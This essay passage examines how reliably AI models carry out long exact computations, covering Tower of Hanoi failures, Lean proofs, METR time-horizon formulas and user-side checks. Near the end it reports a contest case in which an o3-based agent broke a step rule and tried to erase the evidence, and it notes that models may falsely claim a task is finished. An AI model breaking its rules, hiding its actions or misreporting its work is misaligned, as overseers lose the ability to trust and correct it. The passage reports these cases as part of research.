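The proofs are much weaker evidence about long executions. Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), so a model can replace a step that fails. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. To have a 50% chance of writing that many lines without an error, a model would have to average only one mistake in about 19 million lines. With a checker,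 it can make many more mistakes and fix them. A theorem also usually has more than one proof, whereas one illegal move invalidates a submitted list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

The unit distance proof is a better test of a model working alone. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had helped, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the question and said that the model reasons as a person would. But OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't count the steps or see how many mistakes the model corrected.

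Other frontier models of 2026 still failed at long computations. In tests by Koplow and colleagues, the models wrote working code but could almost never carry out the same computation themselves. This result is the strongest reason not to treat the collapse as proof that a model can't reason.

### Where scientists disagree

Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that researchers agreed that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results but disagreed about how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that models are more accurate when they write out their working, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed. The article cites a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of thinking steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions.

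Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, thinking tokens make the model more likely to retrieve something useful, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. He believes that the Apple study exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit of their training and of their ability to follow steps, and that this limit is higher in newer models. The horizon is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test, because it predicts failures on executions much longer than those in training. The rest is harder to test, since almost any correct answer could count as approximate retrieval.

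Bubeck called the Apple results wrong and blamed them on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no test results to support this. The researchers interviewed acknowledged that failures found in smaller, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

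## What do long exact executions say about reliability in ordinary use?

A model that can't write out a thousand moves without a mistake can still be useful for most work, because someone can usually notice and fix mistakes along the way. The puzzles are a good guide to jobs with many small steps and no checks, where the whole result has to be right, but a poor guide to how large a software project an agent can finish.

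### Right once and right every time

A benchmark score is usually an average over separate questions. If a job needs 34 correct answers in a row, a model that gets 98% of such questions right will finish it only about half the time. If the job needs 100, the model will finish it about 13% of the time.

The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose two models each score 98% on 500 questions. One always misses the same ten questions, and the other has a 2% chance of missing each question. The first can complete a chain of any length that avoids those ten questions, while the second can fail at any step. A tester has to ask the same questions more than once to tell the models apart.

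*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them. The largest gap between the one-success score and the consistency score for any of the 18 models was 80 points.

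A drop of about this size is unsurprising. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four questions in a family right at most 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, while only eight of the 136 families test whether a model can manipulate symbols by rule. The exam is good evidence that single-try scores overstate consistency, but it has little to do with how mistakes build up over a long execution.

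### Which jobs resemble the puzzle?

The formula pᵗ applies only if mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose a model copies 500 records and gets one in 500 wrong on average. It will get all of them right 37% of the time. If a check catches 19 out of 20 mistakes and the model then corrects them, it will end up with all of them right 95% of the time, the same as if its error rate had been one-twentieth as high. Much programming works like this, because an agent can run its code, see an error message and try again.

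Copying records without a check is closer to the puzzle, but a wrong entry in one row leaves the other rows right, whereas a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi usually ruins the moves after it. One wrong row may not matter in a mailing list, but it does in a payroll, and the finished table doesn't show which row is wrong. A running balance is worse because an error carries into every later line.

Real tasks also differ from the running sum that Sinha and colleagues used to measure execution. In them, an agent may have many possible actions, some much harder than others, and more than one plan may work. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe improvement on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

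To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic settings, they read failed attempts that another team had annotated. The attempts came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; WebShop, a simulated online store; and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake or built on one, for example by misjudging their progress from their own earlier output. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning.

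These are shares of the failures, not of all attempts, and Sinha and colleagues warn that judging which steps are correct is subjective. A bigger problem is that the agents made these mistakes on their own, rather than researchers inserting them to test their effect. An agent that repeats a bad search might have done so even with a clean history, because the task is too hard for it. The estimates show that agents often get stuck in their own mistakes, but not that seeing the mistakes causes this.

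Newer agents may also be better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that don't work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a large improvement when they read failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and by a later model. Agents still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback, and a model writing out a list of moves doesn't get clear feedback either.

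### Measuring tasks in hours

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the agents have tools.

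Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

and the horizon for a required success rate q is T × ln(q) / ln(0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives it a 24% chance on a two-hour task. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday has a 25% chance of getting through Monday and Tuesday.

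The formula has one number to fit and matched the data about as well as METR's curve, which has two. But it predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula would give 44 minutes at 80%.

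In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more general formula, which can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller k it falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. The table shows the results of both formulas for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon.

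| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant rate | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, between the two predictions. The formulas differ most at 99%. METR publishes no measurements at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

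Another objection is that the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. If an agent had a constant failure rate per minute of human time and a two-hour horizon, it would complete 99% of the 2-minute tasks and 84% of the 30-minute tasks.

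A curve of success against task length can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, so Zhao compares repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely, on average, as one successful run of a two-hour task. For all five frontier models in METR's older data, two successes on the shorter task were more common than one on a task twice as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. In the newer data, the result depends on whether METR measured the human times or estimated them. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which these data can't confirm. We still don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through real tasks.

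The wide variation in success between tasks of the same length may matter more to someone who uses an agent. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

### How long are the horizons now?

Horizons have grown rapidly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra's at about a work week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,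 2026) found that treating the human task times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If a model succeeds on 50% of tasks that are one work week (40 hours) long, a constant failure rate would mean that it succeeds on 99% of tasks only when they are 35 minutes long. If the failure rate instead fell during the task, following a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k = 0.6, that length would be two minutes.

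Results from inside companies are less impressive than benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style estimates of time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the estimates are converted from a general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

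These horizons don't carry over to long exact executions without tools. Under the constant-rate formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a 37% chance of completing a task that takes a person 85 minutes. Writing out the ten-disk solution takes about that long, but in the Apple study the model almost never succeeded. With code, the same job is trivial. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or programs could share them. By that standard, applying a rule to a thousand rows is a very short task done a thousand times, and a week-long horizon doesn't guarantee that every row will be right.

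### Failures that a user can't see

Stopping early, running out of room and making a wrong move all scored zero in the Apple study, but they affect a user very differently. If the output ends with a note that the list is too long, the user has lost some time but knows to try something else. An answer cut short by the output limit is nearly as easy to spot, since a ten-disk solution takes at least 1,023 moves and a list of 800 can't be complete.

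A list of 1,023 moves with one wrong move in the middle looks just like a correct one. The model's own report is little help, since a model may declare a tower complete when it isn't, as Srivastava and colleagues describe. A person who checks 50 of the moves at random has only about a 5% chance of finding the error.

The model with the higher task accuracy isn't always the better choice. Suppose one model finishes 70 jobs out of 100 correctly and declines the rest, while another finishes 90 correctly and returns the other ten with hidden mistakes. If a hidden mistake would do serious harm, the first model is safer, even though its accuracy is lower.

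An agent may also try to hide what it did. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on OpenAI's o3 that was told to solve an eight-disk tower by hand within 20 steps. The agent broke that rule and then tried to remove the evidence. Contestants designed and refined the paper's scenarios to provoke misbehavior, so this case doesn't show how often it happens.

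### What a user can do

If a job follows a definite rule, the model should write and run a program instead of producing the result itself. The program can still be wrong, but it will usually be wrong in the same way on every similar input, which makes the mistake easier to find. The model should first test the program on a small case with a known answer, such as the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved in seven moves.

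Some jobs have no rule precise enough to program, such as deciding which of a thousand complaints are about billing. Sinha and colleagues make this point about tools in general, and add that a model must execute reliably even to call the right tool. For a job like this, an ordinary program can give the model one complaint at a time with the same instructions and save each answer, much as MAKER did with moves. The user pays for the instructions on every call, but a mistake on one complaint can't affect the next.

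A program can often check work that it couldn't do. For example, it can confirm that every complaint has exactly one label, that no record is missing or repeated, and that copied amounts add up to the original total. Frequent checks are better than one at the end, because if a total is wrong after 50 rows, only those 50 need to be reviewed.

It also makes sense to measure the step error rate on a sample before a long job. If n steps show no mistakes, the true rate e is probably below about 3/n, because the chance of a clean sample, (1 − e)ⁿ, falls to about 5% at that rate. A clean sample of 300 steps therefore leaves room for an error rate of 1%, at which a 1,000-step job would almost never succeed. A small sample can reveal a bad setup, but a user relying on sampling alone would need nearly 60,000 steps without a mistake to show that the job has a 95% chance of success without checks.

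The sample should include late steps, with as much history in the context as the model will have in the real job, because error rates often rise as a run goes on. Running each sampled step several times shows whether voting would help. A step that the model keeps getting wrong needs a program, a different prompt or a person instead of voting.
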